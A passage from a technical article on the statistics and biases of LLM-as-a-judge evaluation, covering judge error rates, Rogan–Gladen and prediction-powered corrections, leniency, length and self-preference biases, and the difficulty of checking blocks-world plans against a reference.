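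If a judge has the same error rates for every model and *J* is above zero, a model with a higher true score also has a higher expected score. The judge can then get every score wrong and still rank the models correctly. Thakur and colleagues found judges much like this. Mistral 7B had a chance-corrected agreement of only 66 out of 100, and a program that passes any response containing a reference answer had 64. Yet their rankings of nine models had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's as a judge. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were probably not hard to rank.

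*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which tests how well models predict the output of software environments, reports a similar result for newer judges. Three judges scored the same predictions against the real output. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient in all seven domains and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but the correlations between the judges' rankings were 0.92 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the choice among these judges hardly affects the ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because the judges could share a preference.

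Judge errors make it harder to tell apart models with similar scores. A real lead of 3 points shrinks to 2.5 points when Gemini 3 Pro judges the answers, while the chance variation stays about the same, so a benchmark needs nearly 50% more questions to detect the lead. In the table above, the human scores differed for 65 of the 66 pairs of models. The judge kept the order in 60 of those pairs, tied three and reversed two, placing GPT-4o above Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B. In all five pairs that the judge tied or reversed, the human scores differed by four plans or fewer.

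A high rank correlation between judges can hide changes in the ranking. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark on planning in physical settings, graded the same responses from five models with three judges. The rank correlation between GPT-5.6-sol and each of the other two judges was 0.90. With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking produces a correlation of 0.90, and two models in the middle did trade places. The correlation therefore doesn't help a reader choose between those two models.

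A judge can also report a difference that people don't see. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of the image generator BAGEL, the judge matched the majority of four annotators better than any two annotators matched each other. The judge scored images made from a reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning, with a margin of 0.11. Two people then graded images for 40 new prompts and found a lead of 0.03, with the same margin. The researchers dropped the claim that the reference description was better.

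#### Error rates that differ by model

A judge that makes different mistakes with different models is a harder problem, because adding questions won't fix it. Thakur and colleagues' data show how this can happen even when the judge doesn't favour any model. They sorted 900 answers by type of error and checked how often GPT-4 Turbo caught each type. It caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers.

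Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly. One model's wrong answers are 90% wrong names and 10% incomplete answers, while the other's are 50% of each. At those rates, GPT-4 Turbo would pass 8% of the first model's wrong answers and 34% of the second's. The second model would score about 13 points higher, although both are equally good by the benchmark's standard.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where judge errors reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so its verdicts on Gemma 3 were close to worthless. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed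 the ranking, scoring Gemma 3 11.5 points lower than Qwen.

These judges were much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro was on plans, so a reversal of this size is unlikely in its plan scores. But smaller reversals are possible even when overall agreement is good. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

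### Gemini 3 Pro as judge of its own plans

Sun and colleagues used the same table to check whether Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, favours its own plans. It scored them 3.3 points higher than people did, and for the other models' plans the difference ranged from −1.7 to +8.3 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge shows no significant preference for its own output.

The data do support "no sign of a preference", but comparing Gemini 3 Pro's rise with InternVL3.5-30B's +8.3 is misleading. People rejected 41 of InternVL3.5-30B's plans and only 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's, so the judge had fewer chances to wrongly pass a Gemini 3 Pro plan. The formula predicts a rise of 0.8 points for a model of Gemini 3 Pro's quality, and the actual rise was 3.3 points, 2.5 more than predicted.

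Those 2.5 points are one and a half plans out of 60, well within chance. The judge also scored Claude Sonnet 4.5, a competitor's model, higher than the formula predicts, and by a wider margin. But 13 rejected plans are too few to tell whether the judge passes its own bad plans 14% of the time, its average rate, or 30%, so a modest preference for its own plans could easily go unnoticed.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

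Rearranging the score formula gives an estimate of the true score:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If Gemini 3 Pro passes 60% of 1,000 plans, the corrected score is (0.600 − 0.143) ÷ 0.828, or about 55%.

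The margin of error has to cover the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the score. With *o* for the observed score, *p* for the corrected one, *n* for the number of answers graded, and *c* and *w* for the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the labelled sample, the standard error is approximately:

√( *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*c* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*w* ) ÷ *J*

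In the example, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is 55% ± 4.4. The usual calculation, which treats every verdict as correct, would give 60% ± 3.0, an interval that doesn't include the corrected score. Dividing by *J* makes the correction unstable for poor judges. At a *J* of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample and in the answers being scored, but the share of correct answers may differ. Researchers could then label one sample and use it to correct the scores of many models.

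Correcting the twelve planning models' scores with the shared error rates moves nine of them closer to the human scores and reduces the average error from 4.2 points to 3.3. The three Qwen scores move further away. Qwen3-VL-32B's score matched the human score exactly before the correction, but afterwards it is 45.1%, 6.6 points too low.

The correction fails on some of the benchmark's main results. When models had to write a whole plan in advance, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 8.4% of InternVL3.5-30B's plans. The corrected score would be (0.084 − 0.143) ÷ 0.828, or −7%. A negative score is impossible, so the judge must have passed less than 14.3% of the wrong plans in this part of the test, and at most 8.4% even if every plan it passed was wrong. InternVL3.5-30B's failed plans each had about two of the benchmark's six kinds of error, which probably made them easier to reject than plans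 with only one.

### Correcting each model with its own labels

Prediction-powered inference does not assume that the judge has the same error rates for every model. It measures the error in the judge's score on a small random sample of one model's answers, then subtracts that error from the judge's score on the rest.

Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers by one model. People and the judge then each grade another 100 of the model's answers, drawn at random from the same kinds of question. People pass 54 and the judge passes 58, with 7 false passes and 3 false fails. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high, so subtracting 4 points from the original 60% gives a corrected score of 56%.

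The margin of error is calculated by counting each false pass as −1, each false fail as +1 and every other answer as 0. The variance of these numbers is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The standard error is √(0.0984/100 + 0.24/1000) ≈ 0.035, which gives an interval of 56% ± 6.9 points. Using only the 100 human labels would give 54% ± 9.8 points, so the judge's verdicts narrow the interval considerably even though they are biased.

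A refinement called PPI++ lets researchers choose how much weight the judge gets:

corrected score = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.8, which gives 55.6% ± 6.4. Getting the same precision without a judge would take about 240 human labels. If the judge is useless, the best λ falls towards zero and the result approaches the estimate from human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very uncertain.

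The method needs correct human labels and a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume researchers select items without regard to earlier results. Researchers who label only the answers on which the judge seems unsure need a version designed for that kind of selection. In either case, the judge's prompt has to be tuned on answers outside the labelled sample, because a judge tuned to fit the sample will look more accurate on it than on other answers.

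*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system compared, and correcting the judge's scores however well they agree with the labels. In one of its demonstrations, which uses simulated data, two versions of a feedback tool seem equally good because the judge rewards long answers and the better version writes shorter ones. The judge's agreement with the labels is 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After correction with 15 labels per version, the better version leads by 1.4 points out of 25, close to the true lead of 1.5.

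If a judge agrees with the human labels on all 30 answers, the method treats the judge as flawless and the interval comes out too narrow. In this case, the same paper suggests adding one invented false pass and one invented false fail to the sample, and disclosing the addition in the report.

#### Choosing between the two corrections

With the same labelled sample, prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method's variance is smaller when the samples are large. However, it needs separate labels for each model. Testing twelve models with 100 labels each takes 1,200 labels, while the Rogan–Gladen correction could use one sample for all of them.

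Fiedler compared both methods on the MMLU-Pro questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 12B over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
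| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Using the same error rates for both models made both comparisons less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. This happened in maths even though the judge's *J* was not clearly different for the two models, at 0.40 and 0.52. PPI++ was the best method, but in biology it overstated Gemma's lead by ten points, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. No correction can fully make up for a judge this inaccurate. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* with an interval for each model, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

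For a small benchmark, it may be better to score the answers with human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise score than using the same number of human labels on the test answers directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

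Sun and colleagues' 60 labels per model would be enough to roughly correct each model's score separately, if the labelled plans were a random sample of the plans being scored. At the judge's average error rate, each correction would have a margin of error of about 7 points, while the typical bias in the table is about 4 points. The corrections would remove the bias on average but leave most models with neighbouring scores too close to rank.

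All these methods correct the judge's score towards the score human labellers would have given, including any errors the labellers made because a reference answer was wrong.

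## Biases that remain when the judge has a reference

A judge is biased when its errors depend on a feature unrelated to whether the answer is correct. If a judge fails 5% of correct short answers and 15% of correct long ones, it is biased against long answers, even if its overall agreement with people is good.

The cleanest way to measure a bias is to change one feature of an answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes. This test needs no human labels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes bias as judgments that differ when someone modifies the response or the instruction. Researchers can also compare a judge's error rates on natural answers that differ in the feature, but then they need human labels, because longer answers, for example, may really be better.

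Much of this research is about judges that choose the better of two answers, so its results may not apply to a judge that checks one answer against a reference.

### Leniency

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) had models turn ideas from published machine-learning papers into research plans. One idea can have several equally good plans, so the judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each new plan, such as whether it defines a metric for a certain effect, rather than comparing it with the paper's plan. A model derived the questions from the paper's plan.

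Two people graded one plan for each of 30 papers. They agreed on 88.4% of the questions (a kappa of 0.77), and a third person settled the rest. All five LLM judges made more false passes than false fails, although their prompt asked for a strict interpretation.

People answered "no" to more than half of the questions, so error rates are a better test of leniency than counts. The published accuracy, precision and recall of four of the judges all imply that people answered "yes" to about 44% of the questions, and from that share we can calculate the approximate rates:

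| Judge | Passed when people said no | Failed when people said yes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 4% |

The judges are lenient, but how much varies a lot by model. GPT-5-mini almost never rejected a good item but accepted more than a quarter of the bad ones, while GPT-5 was nearly balanced between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.

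The researchers chose o4-mini as their judge, which agreed with the final labels on 89.6% of the questions. This isn't directly comparable to the 88.4% agreement between the two people, which measures how often they agreed with each other. Whenever they disagreed, the third person's decision made exactly one of them right, so each matched the final labels about 94% of the time on average. That average is slightly inflated because their own grades went into the labels. By that standard, o4-mini matched the labels less often than a single person did, and GPT-5 matched them about as often.

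The wording of the questions probably contributes to the leniency. Many ask whether a plan cites a certain paper "or similar work", which leaves the judge to decide what is similar enough. A long plan nearly always contains something similar.

A reference answer makes judges stricter. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to both answer and grade 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin then removed parts of the marking guide for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria raised the judges' scores by 1.6% of full marks. Removing the official answer as well raised them by 7.4%, and a measure of how consistently the judges scored the same answers (1 is perfect) fell from 0.89 to 0.63. No person graded these answers, so the experiment can't show that the stricter scores were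 right. But on Sun and colleagues' labelled plans, where errors could be counted, Gemini 3 Pro made 52 more false passes without a reference.

Some judges given a reference have still passed answers with no content, and retraining reduced this. Lin's judges, however, gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings.

Researchers can also write leniency into the instructions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had instructions to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the reference, unless it contradicted the reference or matched a known wrong answer. The aim was to be fair to wordy responses. Two of the researchers also graded 235 responses, and GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% of them and with the other on 86.0%. Because the researchers followed the same rules as GPT-4o, these figures don't show whether the rules were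 too generous.

### Differences in strictness

Judges can rank answers in nearly the same order and still give them different marks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PlanBench-V* with questions about urban planning maps, such as which districts are adjacent or what is wrong with a proposed scheme. Three graduate students answered 40 questions, and four judges scored the answers from 0 to 2 using the same marking guides.

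| Judge | Average score | Share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.377 | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.342 | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.289 | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.255 | 62.8% |

Scores from two different judges aren't comparable. The rank correlation between any two judges was above 0.75, but the most lenient judge gave scores 6 points higher out of 100 than the strictest. That gap is larger than the 4.4 points separating the 2026 models in second to fifth place on the benchmark.

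Chen and colleagues write that reference answers with the critical points marked substantially narrow the gap between lenient and strict judges. This is plausible, because marked points leave less for the judge to decide, but the evidence is thin. They don't report the judges' average scores with and without the marked points. They cite correlations of above 0.89 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o and above 0.75 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, which match the figures for the comparison in the table. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness, because it stays the same if one judge takes a tenth of a point off every answer.

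### Wording close to the reference

A judge that compares two texts could easily mistake similar words for similar meaning. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that when judges rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, their ratings were strongly influenced by passages that repeated the query's exact words. The judges also overrated passages in general, though less so when giving yes-or-no verdicts. In reference-based grading, relying on matching words would lead a judge to pass wrong answers that copy the reference's phrasing and fail correct answers that don't.

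The one direct check against human grades found no bias toward answers worded like the reference. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, includes 45 solutions that people graded without knowing who wrote them. The human grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with the reference. This is to be expected, since good solutions tend to use the right legal terms. The judge's grade minus the human grade correlated at −0.54 with BLEU, so the judge rewarded closeness to the reference less than people did.

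The finding is decent evidence against a strong preference for reference-like wording, but it doesn't show that the judge penalizes close wording. Subtracting the human grade builds a negative correlation into the result, so a judge that gave all 45 solutions the same grade would get −0.70. The human graders used the same reference-based guide, so they may have had some of the same preference.

Templated references allow a better test of whether the judge favors answers worded like the reference. If the reference is "block B is on top of block C", a script can put the same facts into a second template, giving "C is directly underneath B", and produce thousands of correct answers worded differently from their references. The bias is measured by how much more often the judge fails these answers than correct answers in the original wording. Swapping B and C in the original template gives wrong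 answers that share nearly every word with the reference, which tests for false passes.

A related risk is that references drafted by a model may favor other models from the same family. In PlanBench-V, Qwen2.5-VL-72B drafted the reference answers, and professional planners corrected and rewrote them. Qwen3.6-Plus later came first with 1.70, well ahead of the runner-up's 1.47. This is weak evidence of bias, since Qwen3.6-Plus may simply be the best model and another Qwen model came last in the same group. Regrading a sample against reworded references would show whether the original wording helped Qwen3.6-Plus.

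### Length and confident tone

Within a single question, all six of Lin's judges gave longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. This may not reflect a bias toward length itself, since Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet the two models' average scores were within 0.01 of each other. Lin concludes that longer answers score higher because they cover more of what the marking guide asks for.

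*Play Favorites* (2025) supports this. Judges' scores rose with length there too, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for how people had scored the same answers. Lin's comparison is less conclusive because the long answers all came from one model. If those answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have offset their lower quality.

A more direct test of length bias is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and have judges compare it with the original. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the original in more than 99% of comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 92%. These judges were comparing two answers without a reference, but the result makes it unlikely that recent models generally prefer length for its own sake.

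A checklist can favor longer answers even when the judge is unbiased. Idea2Plan's questions check whether a plan mentions certain things, so a longer plan has more chances to mention them. When the researchers allowed longer plans, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher, though GPT-5 stayed in first place. A better judge wouldn't change this, because the checklist would need questions that a plan fails if it includes something wrong or unnecessary.

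Long reasoning before the final answer is easier to handle. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) deletes it before the judge sees the response, so the reasoning can't obscure the answer.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that an answer with a subtle mistake may still score well if it is phrased confidently, and that citing research or experts, even invented ones, may raise a score. A reference should help a lot with mistakes about facts it contains. If it lists three blocks on the table, a confident "four" still doesn't match. A reference helps much less with claims it doesn't mention, because the judge has nothing to check them against.

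### A judge's own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured whether judges are more lenient towards their own answers when a program can determine the right verdict. They divided two false-pass rates:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

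A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio divides by the rate for other models because a judge may be lenient towards every model. The researchers used IFEval, which has simple instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether code passes a given test.

| Judge | Accuracy on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
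| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code but had by far the highest ratio. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. GPT-5's own code fails few tests, so wrongly passing those failures hardly affects its overall accuracy. On the simple instructions, where compliance is easy to see, the ratios were much closer to 1, and GPT-5's was too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

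Strong models may fail only on hard problems, where their mistakes are hard for anyone to spot, but that explains only part of GPT-5's ratio. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve of their judges were right about them, and the ratio was still 14 on the hardest group and about 7 on a much easier one.

This may be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code will probably misread it the same way when it grades the code, and so miss the error. Grouping answers by how hard they are for the average judge can't rule that out. A correct reference should fix a repeated mistake, as it did for Krumdick and colleagues' judges on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, but it wouldn't necessarily fix a preference for a familiar style.

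Lin's results fit this explanation. With the marking guide, the GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave their own model's answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The Claude judges gave GPT's answers 0.861 and Claude's 0.864. Both sets of judges scored Claude's answers slightly higher, but the gap was smaller with the Claude judges, so neither set showed a preference for its own model. Two models and 24 questions are not enough to rule out the bias in general.

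Judges' preference for their own answers is large enough to affect rankings when the criteria leave more to judgment. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that include tone, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, after allowing for its general strictness. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly reacting to the text rather than the model's name.

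Pombal and colleagues found that judges can also favor models from their own family, so choosing a judge that isn't itself under test is not always enough. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't remove it. A vote also can't correct an error that most of the judges make, such as the leniency of all five judges in Idea2Plan.

### The wording of the grading prompt

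Two prompts that mean the same thing can lead to different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured this effect for 25 judges on four tasks, subtracting the disagreement between identical runs to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. Rewording still reduced agreement for almost every judge and task. The loss was usually largest when the judge had to rate how coherent a text was, a much vaguer question than whether two answers match.

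Zhao and colleagues found that a judge's choices changed little when its prompt was reworded, unless the new wording changed the rule. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare 50 pairs of answers to financial questions. Both answers in a pair gave the same number, but one left out a step of the calculation. Claude chose the complete answer 92% of the time with the original prompt, and 93% and 95% of the time with two rewordings that kept the same rule. With a third version, which required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude declared a tie every time.

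For a judge with a reference, the second kind of change is more dangerous. An answer that includes the reference but adds a false statement can fail under "Pass if the answer agrees with the reference" and pass under "Pass if the answer contains the reference", even though the two instructions look equivalent. Chen and colleagues also found that adding more criteria, such as style and fluency, made the judge's scores less stable and less like those of experts, so they dropped style. They advise keeping the prompt short and adding worked examples or marked critical points.

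### Order and formatting in comparisons of two answers

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the judges they tested did so. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't make this error.

The effect has also become much smaller. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which has the same main title as Thakur and colleagues' earlier paper, found it negligible in five judges. Formatting mattered far more. On 30 pairs with identical content, two people chose the version with headings and lists 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

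Formatting probably matters less when the judge checks an answer against a reference than when it compares two equally good answers, because in the comparison it has only the formatting to go on. Pombal and colleagues similarly found much stronger self-preference in comparisons than in yes-or-no grading. Pairwise studies therefore give a poor estimate of how large these biases are in reference-based grading.

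### Reasoning models as judges

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that reason at length before answering with close relatives that don't. All the tests were pairwise. RewardBench and JudgeBench measure general accuracy. The instruction test uses pairs in which one answer is better overall but the other is better in one respect, such as helpfulness. It measures how often a judge that chose the better overall answer switches when asked only about that respect. BiasBench measures how well a judge resists features such as length and concrete detail. Each cell gives the percentage score without reasoning, then with it.

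| Models | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Instruction test | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 95.2 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 83.2 → 91.1 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 95.7 → 97.4 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 82.5 → 91.2 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

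The reasoning models were more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. All four were better at following instructions but did worse on BiasBench. Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge works through a list of qualities and so gives too much credit to long or very detailed answers.

The BiasBench scores in the table are all multiples of 1.25% before rounding, which suggests a test of 80 questions. If so, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got 13 and 12 fewer right than their relatives, a substantial drop. The two newer Qwen models got only 3 and 4 fewer, which could be chance. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the opposite for the small Qwen 3 4B. With reasoning, its verdicts stayed the same under changes in length 83% of the time, compared with 74% without. So it isn't clear that reasoning makes current judges more superficial, but it doesn't eliminate the problem.

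Telling the judge what to look for helped more. Huang, Wu and colleagues had the judge follow a written plan that separated the main criteria from secondary ones. This raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on BiasBench from 65% to 97.5% and QwQ-32B's from 67.5% to 95%. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose slightly. Much of the gain came from plans the researchers had written for each type of problem. When the models wrote the plans alone, they reached only 81% and 84%.

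A reference answer partly replaces the judge's own reasoning, since it states what the answer has to contain. In Lin's study, more reasoning changed a judge's average score by at most 0.6% of full marks when the judge had the marking guide. Without the official answer, judges that reasoned less gave scores further from the original ones.

### What happens when a judge has to ignore presentation

The usual remedy for superficial biases is to tell the judge to ignore formatting, length and polish. Zhao and colleagues tested what else this instruction changes, starting with pairs of answers that had the same content, except that one displayed sources. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with sources in 86% of comparisons on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in about half. With a strict prompt, all three always declared a tie, the correct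 verdict.

They then used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one that displayed sources left out a necessary step of the supporting evidence. Two people preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs and called the other 9 ties. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer as the prompt became stricter.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
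|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks sourced | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore sources, length and polish unless they affect the substance | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, and use support only to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

Nearly all the lost decisions became ties. The collapse in the last row is unsurprising, because that prompt instructs the judge to ignore differences in supporting detail. The fourth row is more worrying, because its prompt allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, yet Claude and DeepSeek often failed to do so.

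The mildest warning, in the second row, looks like the best choice. On another 100 pairs, where the answer with sources was only slightly vaguer, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer half the time under the ordinary prompt. With the mildest warning, none of the three judges chose the vaguer answer, and they lost at most 3 points on the pairs with a real difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The judge first rewrites both answers as plain records of their claims, reasoning and missing support, and then compares the records without seeing the originals. All three judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons. But the method costs more than five times as much as a single verdict, and the judge already does part of the grading in the first step by noting what is missing.

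A judge that can only pass or fail an answer cannot call a tie, so if an instruction to ignore presentation also makes it overlook a missing step, it will probably produce more false passes. Anyone who adds such an instruction should regrade the labelled sample and compare the judge's specificity before and after.

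## Why plans are hard to check

Even a judge with none of these biases can misjudge a plan. Whether a plan works depends on how each step changes the world, and the wording of the plan doesn't show that. The three-block world illustrates most of the difficulties once it has a fourth block. Blocks A, C and D are on the table, B is on top of A, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on top of C. The table traces three plans:

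| Step | Reference | Alternative | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack B from A: the hand holds B, A is clear | Unstack B from A: the hand holds B, A is clear | Unstack B from A: the hand holds B, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down B: B is on the table, the hand is empty | Stack B on D: B is on D, the hand is empty | Pick up A: impossible, because the hand holds B |
| 3 | Pick up A: the hand holds A | Pick up A: the hand holds A | Put down B: never reached |
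| 4 | Stack A on C: goal reached | Stack A on C: goal reached | Stack A on C: never reached |

The alternative is as good as the reference because it has the same length and the goal doesn't specify where B should end up. The near-copy has the reference's four actions with the middle two swapped, and it fails at step 2.

The error in the near-copy is easy to miss. Its four actions have nine preconditions in total, and the plan violates only one, that the hand must be empty when it picks up A. A reader who overlooks this will find nothing else wrong. The hand "holds" A and B at once, puts down B and stacks A on C, and the blocks end up exactly where they do in the reference plan.

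### Likeness to the reference

An exact comparison rejects both plans, so it wrongly fails the alternative. A comparison that ignores order gives the near-copy a perfect score, because all four of its actions appear in the reference, and gives the alternative a lower score, because it shares only three.

Counting matches step by step doesn't work in general, although here it puts the valid alternative ahead, three matches to two. A plan that leaves out "put down B" fails for the same reason as the near-copy, yet it is one deletion away from the reference. The valid alternative is one replacement away, so counting edits can't distinguish the two plans.

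A more refined score does little better. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) measures how close a model's plan comes to one written by a planning program. An action gets 1 point if it matches at the same position, 0.5 if it matches at another position, 0.25 if only its name is right, and 0.125 if the name is wrong but the objects are similar. Averaged over the four actions, the alternative would score 0.78 against the single reference, and the near-copy would score 0.75.

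Armony and colleagues avoid this problem by using a validator to check which plans are valid and comparing each model's plan with the most similar of five valid plans, because a single reference can be too strict. A judge prompted only to check whether a plan "matches the reference" has neither safeguard.

### Where judges can go wrong

The example has exactly two four-step solutions. Every extra clear block on the table adds another, because the hand can put B on it too. The number of longer solutions is unlimited, since the hand can first pick up D and put it down any number of times. No benchmark can list them all, so a judge will keep encountering correct plans that aren't in its reference.

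Only some actions in a plan can be reordered. Suppose the goal also requires D to be on B, and the reference ends by picking up D and stacking it on B. The hand can move A and D in either order, but the rest of the sequence is fixed, so only two of the 720 ways to order the six actions work. A judge that requires the reference's order rejects one of those two, and a judge that ignores order accepts all 720.

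*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) combines an order-sensitive similarity score with one that ignores order, so that harmless reordering lowers the score only slightly. This is reasonable because a planning program produces both of the plans being compared, whereas a plan from a language model may put actions in an impossible order. Models have also had trouble with order. Armony and colleagues cite work by Lal and colleagues in which models wrongly changed their answers when independent actions were reordered.

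#### One false precondition

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated four models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions and found that actions with unmet preconditions were the most common failure. In the latest version of their study, which uses plans generated in the summer of 2026, Armony and colleagues found that 58.3% of invalid plans fail at the first action. A judge can catch these failures by comparing the first action with the starting state.

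Later errors are harder to catch because the judge has to keep track of every earlier change. If it updates the state correctly at 99% of steps, it gets through a four-step plan without a mistake 96% of the time, but through a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. A mistake can make the judge miss a real error or report one that isn't there.

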